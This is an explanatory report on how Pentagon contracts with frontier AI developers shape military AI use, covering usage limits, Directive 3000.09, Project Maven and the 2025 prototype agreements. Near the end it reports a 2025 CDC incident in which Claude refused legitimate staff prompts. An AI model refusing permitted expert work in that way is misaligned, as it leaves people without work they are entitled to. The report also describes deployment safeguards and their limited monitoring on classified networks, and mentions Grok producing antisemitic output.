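# How government contracts with AI developers shape military AI use and industry restraint

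## How armed forces buy AI, and what can limit its use

Since 2025 the armed forces of the United States and other countries have bought frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models available at a given time, directly from the companies that develop them. These models include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT series. The same model can draft emails for an office worker and summarize intercepted messages for an intelligence analyst, and very little in the software limits it to either job. Contracts between developers and governments have therefore become one of the main ways of deciding which military uses are acceptable.

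Developers publish usage policies, which are rules on how customers may use a model. Each prohibited use is a usage limit, which the companies often call a "red line". Two of these limits have caused most of the conflict. One covers fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The other covers mass domestic surveillance, or large-scale monitoring of a country's own residents, though the contracts and the parties define it differently.

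The main buyer is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. An executive order of September 2025 gave it the secondary name Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon wants an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. It argues that a vendor's policy should not decide what soldiers may do in a war, because commanders answer to elected civilians and to the law in a way that vendors do not. Developers object partly because of gaps in the law and partly because of the technology's limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense but that today's frontier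 models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

### From the developer to the user

AI developers seldom deliver their models directly to military users. The models usually run in the data centers of cloud providers, which rent out storage and computing power. According to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice study (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), the Pentagon in 2022 awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

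In many cases, the next company in the chain is an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a military system. Palantir is the best-known one. Its Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 pilot project to spot people and objects in drone footage. It now draws on satellite images, radar, phone locations and social media, and the Army has used it to find and choose targets. Toh and Ayoub put planned spending on it at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. They also describe a $100 million contest that the Pentagon opened in January 2026 for technology to direct swarms of drones. One successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, would use an OpenAI model as one component of its system, to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions.

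As a last step, the Pentagon has to certify a model before anyone can run it on the classified networks used for secret work, which have no open connection to the internet. By March 2026, it had certified Claude and Grok.

Every link in this chain has its own contract, and a usage policy reaches the end user only if each contract includes it. A developer further from the end user also knows less about how its AI is used. It can inspect requests to its public service on its own servers, but it generally cannot inspect those on a classified network unless the contract gives its security-cleared staff access.

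### Prototype agreements

Military purchasing was designed around hardware. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides the usual purchasing cycle into six phases: working out the operational need, specifying technical requirements, looking for suppliers, evaluating and selecting, managing the contract and delivery, and review. The F-35 fighter went from first concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011, whereas a frontier AI model can be out of date in months.

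The Federal Acquisition Regulation, a government-wide rulebook, supplies many of the terms of an ordinary US procurement contract, including rules on competition, pricing, audits and disputes. Most of those rules don't apply to a prototype agreement, which the statute calls an "other transaction". Congress allows the Pentagon to use one to develop and test new technology if, for example, a company that does little defense work plays a significant part, or private parties pay at least a third of the cost. The two sides then negotiate most of the terms themselves, from data rights to termination. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, a production deal can follow without a new competition. In July 2025, the Pentagon engaged four frontier AI developers to build prototypes.

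This freedom helps whichever side bargains better, because such an agreement can easily include either a usage limit or an "any lawful use" clause. Outsiders often cannot tell which one an agreement contains, because the Pentagon seldom publishes the text.

Most writing on responsible military procurement assumes that the state imposes the conditions. Goussac and Boulanin see the contract as fixing what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for failures. An essay by the defense-industry lawyer Anke Allenhöfer in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) goes further and argues that states should turn their duties under the law of war into enforceable rights against the manufacturer, so that it must accept repeated legal reviews as its software changes. In the frontier-model disputes, the supplier is trying to bind the state as well, and it's much less clear what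 a supplier can do when the state breaks a term.

### Four places where a limit can sit

Statutes, department policy, contracts, and deployment safeguards can each limit military AI. Deployment safeguards are technical limits on a model in use: refusals the developer trained into it, filters that screen requests, and restrictions on where the model may run.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | Remedy |
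|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Courts, inspectors general, congressional committees | Court order, prosecution in some cases, loss of funding |
| Department policy | The Pentagon or the president | Officials inside the department; Congress where a law requires notice | Discipline or a halted program; outsiders generally cannot sue |
| Contract | Both parties by agreement | The parties, so far as the developer can observe use | Termination or a claim for breach |
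| Deployment safeguards | The developer or whoever runs the model, within the contract | Whoever holds the logs | The model refuses, or a filter blocks the request |

Statutes are the hardest of these limits to change. Enforcing them depends on someone discovering a breach, and people rarely learn that an agency has watched them in secret.

Policy can change in a day. On June 5, 2026, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and ordered new rules within 90 to 120 days. The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and keeps commanders accountable for civil liberties. But it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and its ban doesn't cover surveillance that is both authorized and lawful.

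The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* concludes that a developer can no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. That is evidently the aim, but the memorandum instructs agencies, so it binds a company only once the terms are in that company's contract.

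Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule covers subcontracts too, and exceptions last at most a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as an order to terminate contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct, but a company negotiating a usage limit would be unwise to rely on the difference. A more severe measure is the supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars the supplier from some or all defense work. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic in 2026.

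Deployment safeguards are the only layer that acts before harm occurs, and they don't require a court ruling. But they are crude, because a filter checks only the text of a request and perhaps an attached file, which usually don't show whether the analyst is authorized to make it. Their legal status has also been uncertain since June 2026. A filter that a developer switches on later without telling the government clearly violates the memorandum. The memorandum's wording leaves open whether a refusal trained into a model before delivery, with the buyer's knowledge, counts as a capability to "prevent use".

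### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, comes up more often in these disputes than any other policy. It took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a version from 2012. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if a human supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

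Both kinds must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and must go through realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request more input.

Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The reviewers check, among other things, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test results, the legal review, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it malfunctions. If the algorithms change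 substantially, the process must start again. That requirement is a poor fit for AI because testing can take longer than a provider needs to build the next version, as *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out.

The 2023 policy prohibits no particular weapon system, according to the Pentagon official responsible for it (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also does not require a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy even under the 2012 version. The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

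Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive governs only the Pentagon and so does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations.

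Outsiders cannot easily tell how the process works in practice. The Pentagon declined to comment in 2023 when asked about reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since given itself a partial view through a provision of the 2026 defense act on notification of waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

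The June 2026 memorandum ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3. No published revision has come to light, and Wood and Hamilton, writing on September 23, still treat the January 2023 directive as current. The Pentagon may have a new version that it has not released.

### Two requests, four layers

Suppose an analyst at a military intelligence agency can use a frontier model on a classified network. The analyst first asks it to search purchased phone-location data and list the Americans who visited a certain building last month.

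Data brokers collect location data from apps and cars and sell it, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought some, as Toh and Ayoub document. They argue that constitutional and statutory protections, including the need for a warrant, should cover much of this data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company, but the agency told the Senate in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as covering data it buys. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. Current statutes therefore probably do not stop the government from searching location data it buys, though a court could still decide otherwise.

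Department policy might limit this use. The agency said in 2021 that its staff needed special permission to search the American portion of such data, and that they had received it five times in two and a half years.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the contract then adds no further restriction. Under a usage limit on mass domestic surveillance, whether the search is allowed depends on how "mass" is defined. The search processes the movements of a great many people to return a few names, so a lawyer could argue either way. The model might refuse if the request makes clear that these people are Americans, but if the request contains only device numbers and coordinates, the model has little basis for judging whether to refuse.

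The analyst's second request is to rank possible targets abroad by military value. No statute forbids making such a list, though the law of war governs any strike that follows. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, which on an ordinary reading excludes a language model on an analyst's screen. Even if the software did count as part of a weapon, the directive would not require senior review, because it classes cueing and prioritizing targets as semi-autonomous functions as long as an operator still selects which targets to engage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of targeting software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, and accepts that this would take a new definition.

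A usage limit on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover the request either, since a person still makes the decision. The model's safeguards are unlikely to block it, because a developer that has sold its model for intelligence work is unlikely to have trained it to refuse that work. So in the ordinary case nothing stops the model from producing the ranking, and the remaining check is the officer who reads it. The officer is supposed to check the list independently but may, Toh and Ayoub warn, become too ready to defer to it. This risk matters more at present than the autonomous weapons discussed in public debate, because the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence of any frontier model operating inside one.

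Three questions about these contracts are in dispute. The first is whether partnerships between AI developers and armed forces raise the risk of war or, as their defenders hold, lower it. The second is whether the terms a government offers one firm change how its rivals compete. The third is whether the deals weaken limits on military use that the industry once shared.

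## 2018 to early 2025: AI companies ban military work, then allow it

Google first set written limits on military AI in June 2018, after pressure from its employees led it to withdraw from Project Maven, the Pentagon's pilot project for analyzing drone footage. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading American developers, including Google, loosened their limits. Maven is the best-documented test of the replacement argument, the claim that a company's refusal to do military work changes only who supplies it.

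### What Google built for Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in the project in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They reported that the software was meant to sort what it detected into as many as 38 categories and let analysts follow people as they came and went. Software of this kind examines video frame by frame and marks what it recognizes. Google said it was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, for use on unclassified footage. It added that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

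That may have been a fair description of the software, but it left out what the reviewer might do next. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders to help analysts interpret images from its 1,100 drones so that it could better target air strikes on the Islamic State. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, also hoped Google would build a kind of Google Earth for war, a map showing each detected object at its coordinates. The journalist Katrina Manson, who spoke to him weekly for a year for a book on the program, described his plans in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The team was also trying from the start to put AI on the drones themselves, and perhaps on missiles.

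Google won the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. According to internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and the program's budget was expected to reach $250 million a year. The sales team called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, apparently meaning a planned contract worth $10 billion over ten years. It also called the faster security certification that came with Maven "priceless". The sales team therefore probably cared more about later contracts than about the one it had just won.

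### The protest and the pledges

About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter in April 2018, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). They asked Google to cancel Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Greene had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with both. They also warned that Maven would hurt Google's ability to compete for talent, a serious threat to a company that depended on scarce AI researchers. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter.

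On June 1, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The lawyer Roland Trope doubts that Google could have left sooner. He explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that standard clauses in defense contracts oblige a company to keep working while a dispute is pending, and that officials consult its performance record before awarding new contracts. Google's contract isn't public, and because Google was a subcontractor, any such duty would have come through ECS. But waiting for the contract to end was clearly the safest way to leave.

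A week later, Google published its AI Principles, in which it said it would not pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ...", or technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In the same document, it promised to continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

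These pledges were looser than the staff had wanted. They restricted one kind of military work and left Google free to sell the Pentagon most other things. Software that labels vehicles for an analyst has many uses, so a lawyer could argue that injuring people is not its principal purpose. There is also no agreed list of international norms on surveillance. It's unclear whether the principles would have barred Maven. Over the next three years, as Trope recounts, Google won defense and intelligence work that included spotting corrosion on Navy ships in drone images, supporting Air Force maintenance, and sharing in a large CIA cloud contract.

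### Who took over the work

Some of Google's technology stayed in Maven after Google left. In early 2019, Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another technology company would take over and would run part of the work on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier, according to an email obtained by The Intercept (2019). The Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, which a different company maintained. That ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the company maintaining them and stopped its Maven work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

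Larger companies took on other parts. Microsoft began work in 2019 and received about $30 million, and Amazon began in 2020 and received about $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. Amazon had been a contender for the original contract, so the Pentagon had known of at least one alternative from the start.

Palantir built the map, but sources differ on when it joined the project. Toh and Ayoub list it among the companies in the 2017 pilot, while Manson, who interviewed the people involved, writes that Cukor approached it only after Google's decision. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyze the data, not merely display it. It then competed with other companies, spending six months developing a pilot that became the Maven Smart System. Defense News (2019) reported that Palantir bought television time during the Army-Navy football game in December 2019 for an advertisement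 that appeared to mock Google. Palantir received a Maven contract worth $91.2 million in September 2020, and the Pentagon later certified it as the system's only possible supplier, according to Poulson in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*.

The replacement argument is right about Maven in that the military still got its tool. The program continued after Google's refusal and grew far beyond what Google's sales team had imagined. But the refusal affected who supplied the tool and how much the Pentagon relied on that supplier. Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the program "brought Palantir back to life". The Pentagon came to depend on Palantir alone for its main targeting software. Palantir's co-founder, Peter Thiel, thought Google had been wrong to leave and said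 that, in a choice between the United States and China, working with the US government was always the ethical decision.

Maven was also an easy case for the argument that a company's refusal is pointless because others will accept the work. Many companies could build object recognition by 2018, and anyone could download TensorFlow for free. In December 2019, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which recruits technology companies for military projects, said that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project. The argument is weaker where only three or four companies can build a comparable product, as with frontier models. It's also partly self-fulfilling, because each company that accepts for this reason gives the next one the same excuse.

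### What the refusal cost the Pentagon

Google's departure seems to have delayed Maven only modestly. Google gave nine months' notice and kept working until its contract ended, and the Maven team kept the algorithms. Apple's purchase of the company maintaining them, which was unrelated to any protest against Maven, may have been just as disruptive. Palantir's map reached the Army's 18th Airborne Corps for targeting tests in 2020. Google might have delivered one earlier, but it had not yet produced the map Cukor wanted when it left.

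Google's effect on the quality of Maven's software is harder to judge. Cukor regarded Google as the best team in the world, but he was working with its cloud division, which needed customers. His first choices there, the research groups DeepMind and Google Brain, had never taken up his approach. Maven's early models were poor whoever supplied them. In Somalia, at the end of 2017, the software recognized an object in one frame and missed it in the next, which made the marks on the screen flicker. Operators disconnected it, then resumed using it after a contractor helped them tune it. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every analyst had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Manson describes the software as "extremely shonky for years after that". With so many problems, the system could have been late with or without Google.

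People who worked on Maven think Google's resistance did much more harm. They argue that better recognition software means better intelligence, and that any delay harms soldiers and civilians. One team member blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, which Maven had not supported, and wrote that they would have lived if the Pentagon had used AI to analyze its drone video sooner. Software that reliably flagged people near a target might have led someone to call off the strike. But blaming Google assumes that it would have made the models reliable by 2021, and that the drone crew would have had them and heeded the warning. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how".

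Outsiders can't settle this because the Pentagon made Maven more secret after the protest. It began refusing freedom-of-information requests about the program soon after the 2018 news coverage, and the budget is classified. Poulson reports in *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased* that a Maven contract of that size has also disappeared from the public record. The staff protest got Google out of Maven, but it may also have made it harder for outsiders to see what the other suppliers were doing.

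### Four reversals in thirteen months

Google's pledges remained in place for almost seven years. By then, large language models had created new military uses for commercial AI, and newer companies had written their own usage policies.

| Company and date | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 10, 2024 | No "military and warfare" use and no "weapons development" | No use that harms people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example | Clearer rules, and room for national security projects such as cybersecurity |
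| Anthropic, June 2024 | One usage policy for every customer | Contract exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis; bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remain | Benefits such as early warning of military action, in time for diplomacy |
| Meta, November 4, 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage use of its Llama models | An exception for US defense and security agencies and their contractors | American open models should win out over Chinese ones |
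| Google, February 4, 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of excluded applications; work must be consistent with international law and human rights | Global competition, and a belief that democracies should lead in AI |

OpenAI did not announce its change, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed. The company first described it as part of a rewrite for readability. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, OpenAI then explained that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such work. The concern was reasonable because "military" is a broad word, but a single exception for defensive cybersecurity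 would have resolved it.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, objected that the company had replaced a clear prohibition with "flexibility and compliance with the law". She pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, and that language models that make things up could add to civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the narrower ban to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in a strict sense. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defending against drones, which is close to what Suchman had predicted.

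OpenAI's old ban on military use may have had little effect. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* cites unnamed sources who say the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models as early as 2023 through Microsoft, which resells them. If that is right, the ban failed because it did not bind Microsoft.

By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI was seeking military customers (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). On October 24, the day the Biden administration published its memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) published its approach to AI and national security and argued that democracies should stay in the lead in AI. Google made almost the same argument less than four months later.

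Anthropic's change was the narrowest. It kept its general policy but wrote exceptions into contracts with particular agencies, so it negotiated its limits on government use with each customer. In an essay that October, Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority over its adversaries. In November, within five months of Anthropic writing its first exceptions, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies, including on networks cleared for secret data. The agencies would use Claude on the platform of Palantir, which had built Maven's map.

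Meta's position was unusual because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, where Meta can't see what they do with it. Days before Meta's November announcement, it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited. The ban had kept out American contractors who followed the license but hadn't stopped these researchers. That is a strong argument for dropping the ban, but only for models that anyone can download.

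Google announced its revision in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that did not mention weapons or surveillance. As background, Google cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and the spread of common standards from bodies such as the G7. Google kept its commitment to international law and human rights, but the law of war permits most weapons, so that commitment does not replace the deleted pledge. Khlaaf's objection to OpenAI's new policy applies even better to Google's, because Google replaced a ban on a type of work with a promise to respect the law. The "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon later demanded is based on the same idea.

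Human Rights Watch responded that Google's decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Some employees objected too, but with much less effect than in 2018. Manson notes that many companies had by then learned to offer objectors jobs elsewhere in the business. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's leaders did not give in when almost 600 employees signed a letter against a classified Pentagon deal in 2026.

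### Contracts, or the prospect of contracts

AI companies probably had less of a shared limit on military work than people remember, which weakens the claim that military deals wore it down. Microsoft and Amazon took Maven work within two years of Google's decision, and Microsoft had been developing headsets for Army combat troops since 2018, according to Toh and Ayoub. The developers that did set limits wrote them separately and in different words. Their common ground before 2024 was a reluctance to build weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic still had rules against building them in early 2025.

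The Pentagon signed its prototype agreements with four frontier developers in July 2025, five months after the last of these policy changes, so those agreements can't have caused them. But OpenAI was already working with DARPA on a smaller deal before it rewrote its policy, and it gave that work as a reason, so at least one company changed its rule to fit a government project.

The companies may have loosened their restrictions because they hoped for larger contracts. Within days of OpenAI's change, Palazzolo suggested in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could open up the lucrative defense market. Google's emails from 2017 show a sales team hoping for larger contracts, but no comparable emails from 2024 have become public. This explanation fits Meta least well because it gives Llama away and so stood to earn little directly from military users, although it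 may have wanted goodwill in Washington.

The companies' own explanations are hard to test because they favor the same decision as their commercial interests. A company will want to sell to the Pentagon whether it sincerely wants democracies to lead in AI or only wants the money. Internal records would help most, especially if they showed whether and when the people who rewrote the policies received sales forecasts or requests from particular agencies. It would also help to compare these companies with developers that had no chance of winning American defense contracts. If those developers relaxed their rules in the same months, rivalry and geopolitics would explain the changes better than the prospect of contracts. The reverse would be true if only the likely bidders relaxed theirs.

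## July 2025: four companies sign with the Pentagon

OpenAI signed a prototype agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI signed similar ones a month later. The buyer, the Pentagon's central AI office, wanted help building "agentic AI workflows", in which a model works through a multi-step task with little supervision (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The office called its approach "commercial-first". The Pentagon would adapt models that companies already sold, and the companies would learn what the military needed. Albon pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) that the office had not specified the missions.

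### What the Pentagon committed to pay

Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, for a total of $800 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend. It obligated, or legally committed, about 1 percent of that. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which is almost certainly xAI's contracting arm, since xAI appears nowhere else on the list.

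OpenAI's agreement began with the same amount. By March 31, 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, the total had grown by one dollar, according to *HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government awards. The extra dollar was probably a formality attached to an amendment. The Pentagon had also extended the agreement from one year to two. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) showed two-year terms and no further money as of August 2025.

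These figures probably understate what the companies earned from the military. Public databases leave out classified spending, and the Pentagon was using Claude through partners' platforms, such as Palantir's, so some of the money would have reached Anthropic indirectly. The companies also had other deals. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is more than the total on record for an agreement nominally worth $200 million. According to Poulson, OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government was a Cyber Command contract of that size.

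Two million dollars is very little for companies of this size, so they must have been attracted by the prospect of later work. HigherGov lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google awards as competed, so a successful prototype could lead directly to a production deal. Google's sales team had valued Project Maven for much the same reason in 2017.

### What the contract papers contain

Outsiders knew little about the terms until September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents covering the 2025 agreements and later amendments. The outlet obtained them through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses litigation to make new technology safer and focuses on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology.

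The stated purpose is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That covers almost anything an army does, and the listed applications range from logistics to "warfighting".

All four agreements provide for an exchange of information that goes well beyond an ordinary software purchase. The Pentagon may give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses, which are test tasks that measure how well a model does a particular job. Such data are hard to get elsewhere, and a developer that wants to improve a model at, say, assessing intelligence reports needs examples of good assessments. The Pentagon may also brief the companies on missions and threats to inform the "development / release" of their technology, so military needs could influence a model before its developer has finished it. The passages The Intercept quotes permit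 this sharing but do not show how much of it took place.

In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, how customers use them and where the technology is heading. They also comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI. Google also reports on how adversaries use AI and leads seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join the military in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated situation and decide what they would do at each stage.

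The companies must also give the Pentagon "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their next models might bring. The contracts give a sensible reason, which is that developers see new capabilities coming before anyone else and can help the military avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. She says their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have dwelt on an AI arms race and speculative "existential" risks. She would prefer independent assessments.

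Independent assessors cannot fully replace the developers, because they can't test a model that the company hasn't shown them. But Khlaaf's objection is stronger against the advice on strategy. A company that advises the Pentagon on adopting frontier AI is advising a customer on how much of the company's product to buy, and warnings about an arms race give that customer a reason to buy more.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, thinks the papers cast doubt on the companies' usage limits. All four companies' contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems", and she notes that Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs well before they publicly defended "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence, because it can also refer to a supply truck or a program that repairs software. The evidence better supports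 her broader point that company engineers work much more closely with the military than the companies' public statements suggested.

Much of the text is still secret. The government added descriptions of work to later versions of the agreements but redacted them, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but perhaps only because the government had not yet released their terms for classified networks. It's also unclear which of the released documents are final. A government lawyer confirmed and then disowned one version of OpenAI's contract, which called for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

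### Claude Gov and its safeguards

The passages The Intercept quotes from the 2025 agreements contain no usage limits. The best evidence of Anthropic's limits is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply-chain risk designation. According to the order, neither side disputed that American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, or that since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

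Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and requiring users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has a much weaker form of the real-time safeguards. The software records a risk score for each prompt but can't block a request or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

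The usage policy for military customers was looser as well. By January 2026, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's first exceptions for government agencies, in June 2024, had kept a ban on malicious cyber operations, so the company had apparently relaxed some restrictions before the dispute began. But the military policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the government, a partner or the press.

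The Pentagon originally justified the designation largely by arguing that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after deployment, and some early commentary also assumed that the company could watch military use and stop it. Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified military networks, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The government later backed away from this argument, and by August 2026 the district court could describe the lack of access as undisputed. The court's account of Claude Gov relies mainly on filings that accompanied Anthropic's own motion, and the judge did not necessarily inspect the software. But the government had the models on its networks and a strong reason to contradict Anthropic if it could.

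The two limits do not seem to have worried the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 agreement. The government's lawyers did repeatedly cite a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some staff prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The incident still helps explain why the government wants special versions, since a refusal that makes sense for the general public can obstruct an expert's legitimate work.

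### Testing before purchase

Critics complained in the summer of 2025 that the Pentagon had chosen the four companies without showing that their models were fit for military use. Days before the announcement, xAI's Grok had produced antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that the Pentagon's AI office would not give details when asked how it had vetted the models. A defense official said that the office would assess the models' opportunities and risks as part of the prototyping, and that it was managing risk throughout.

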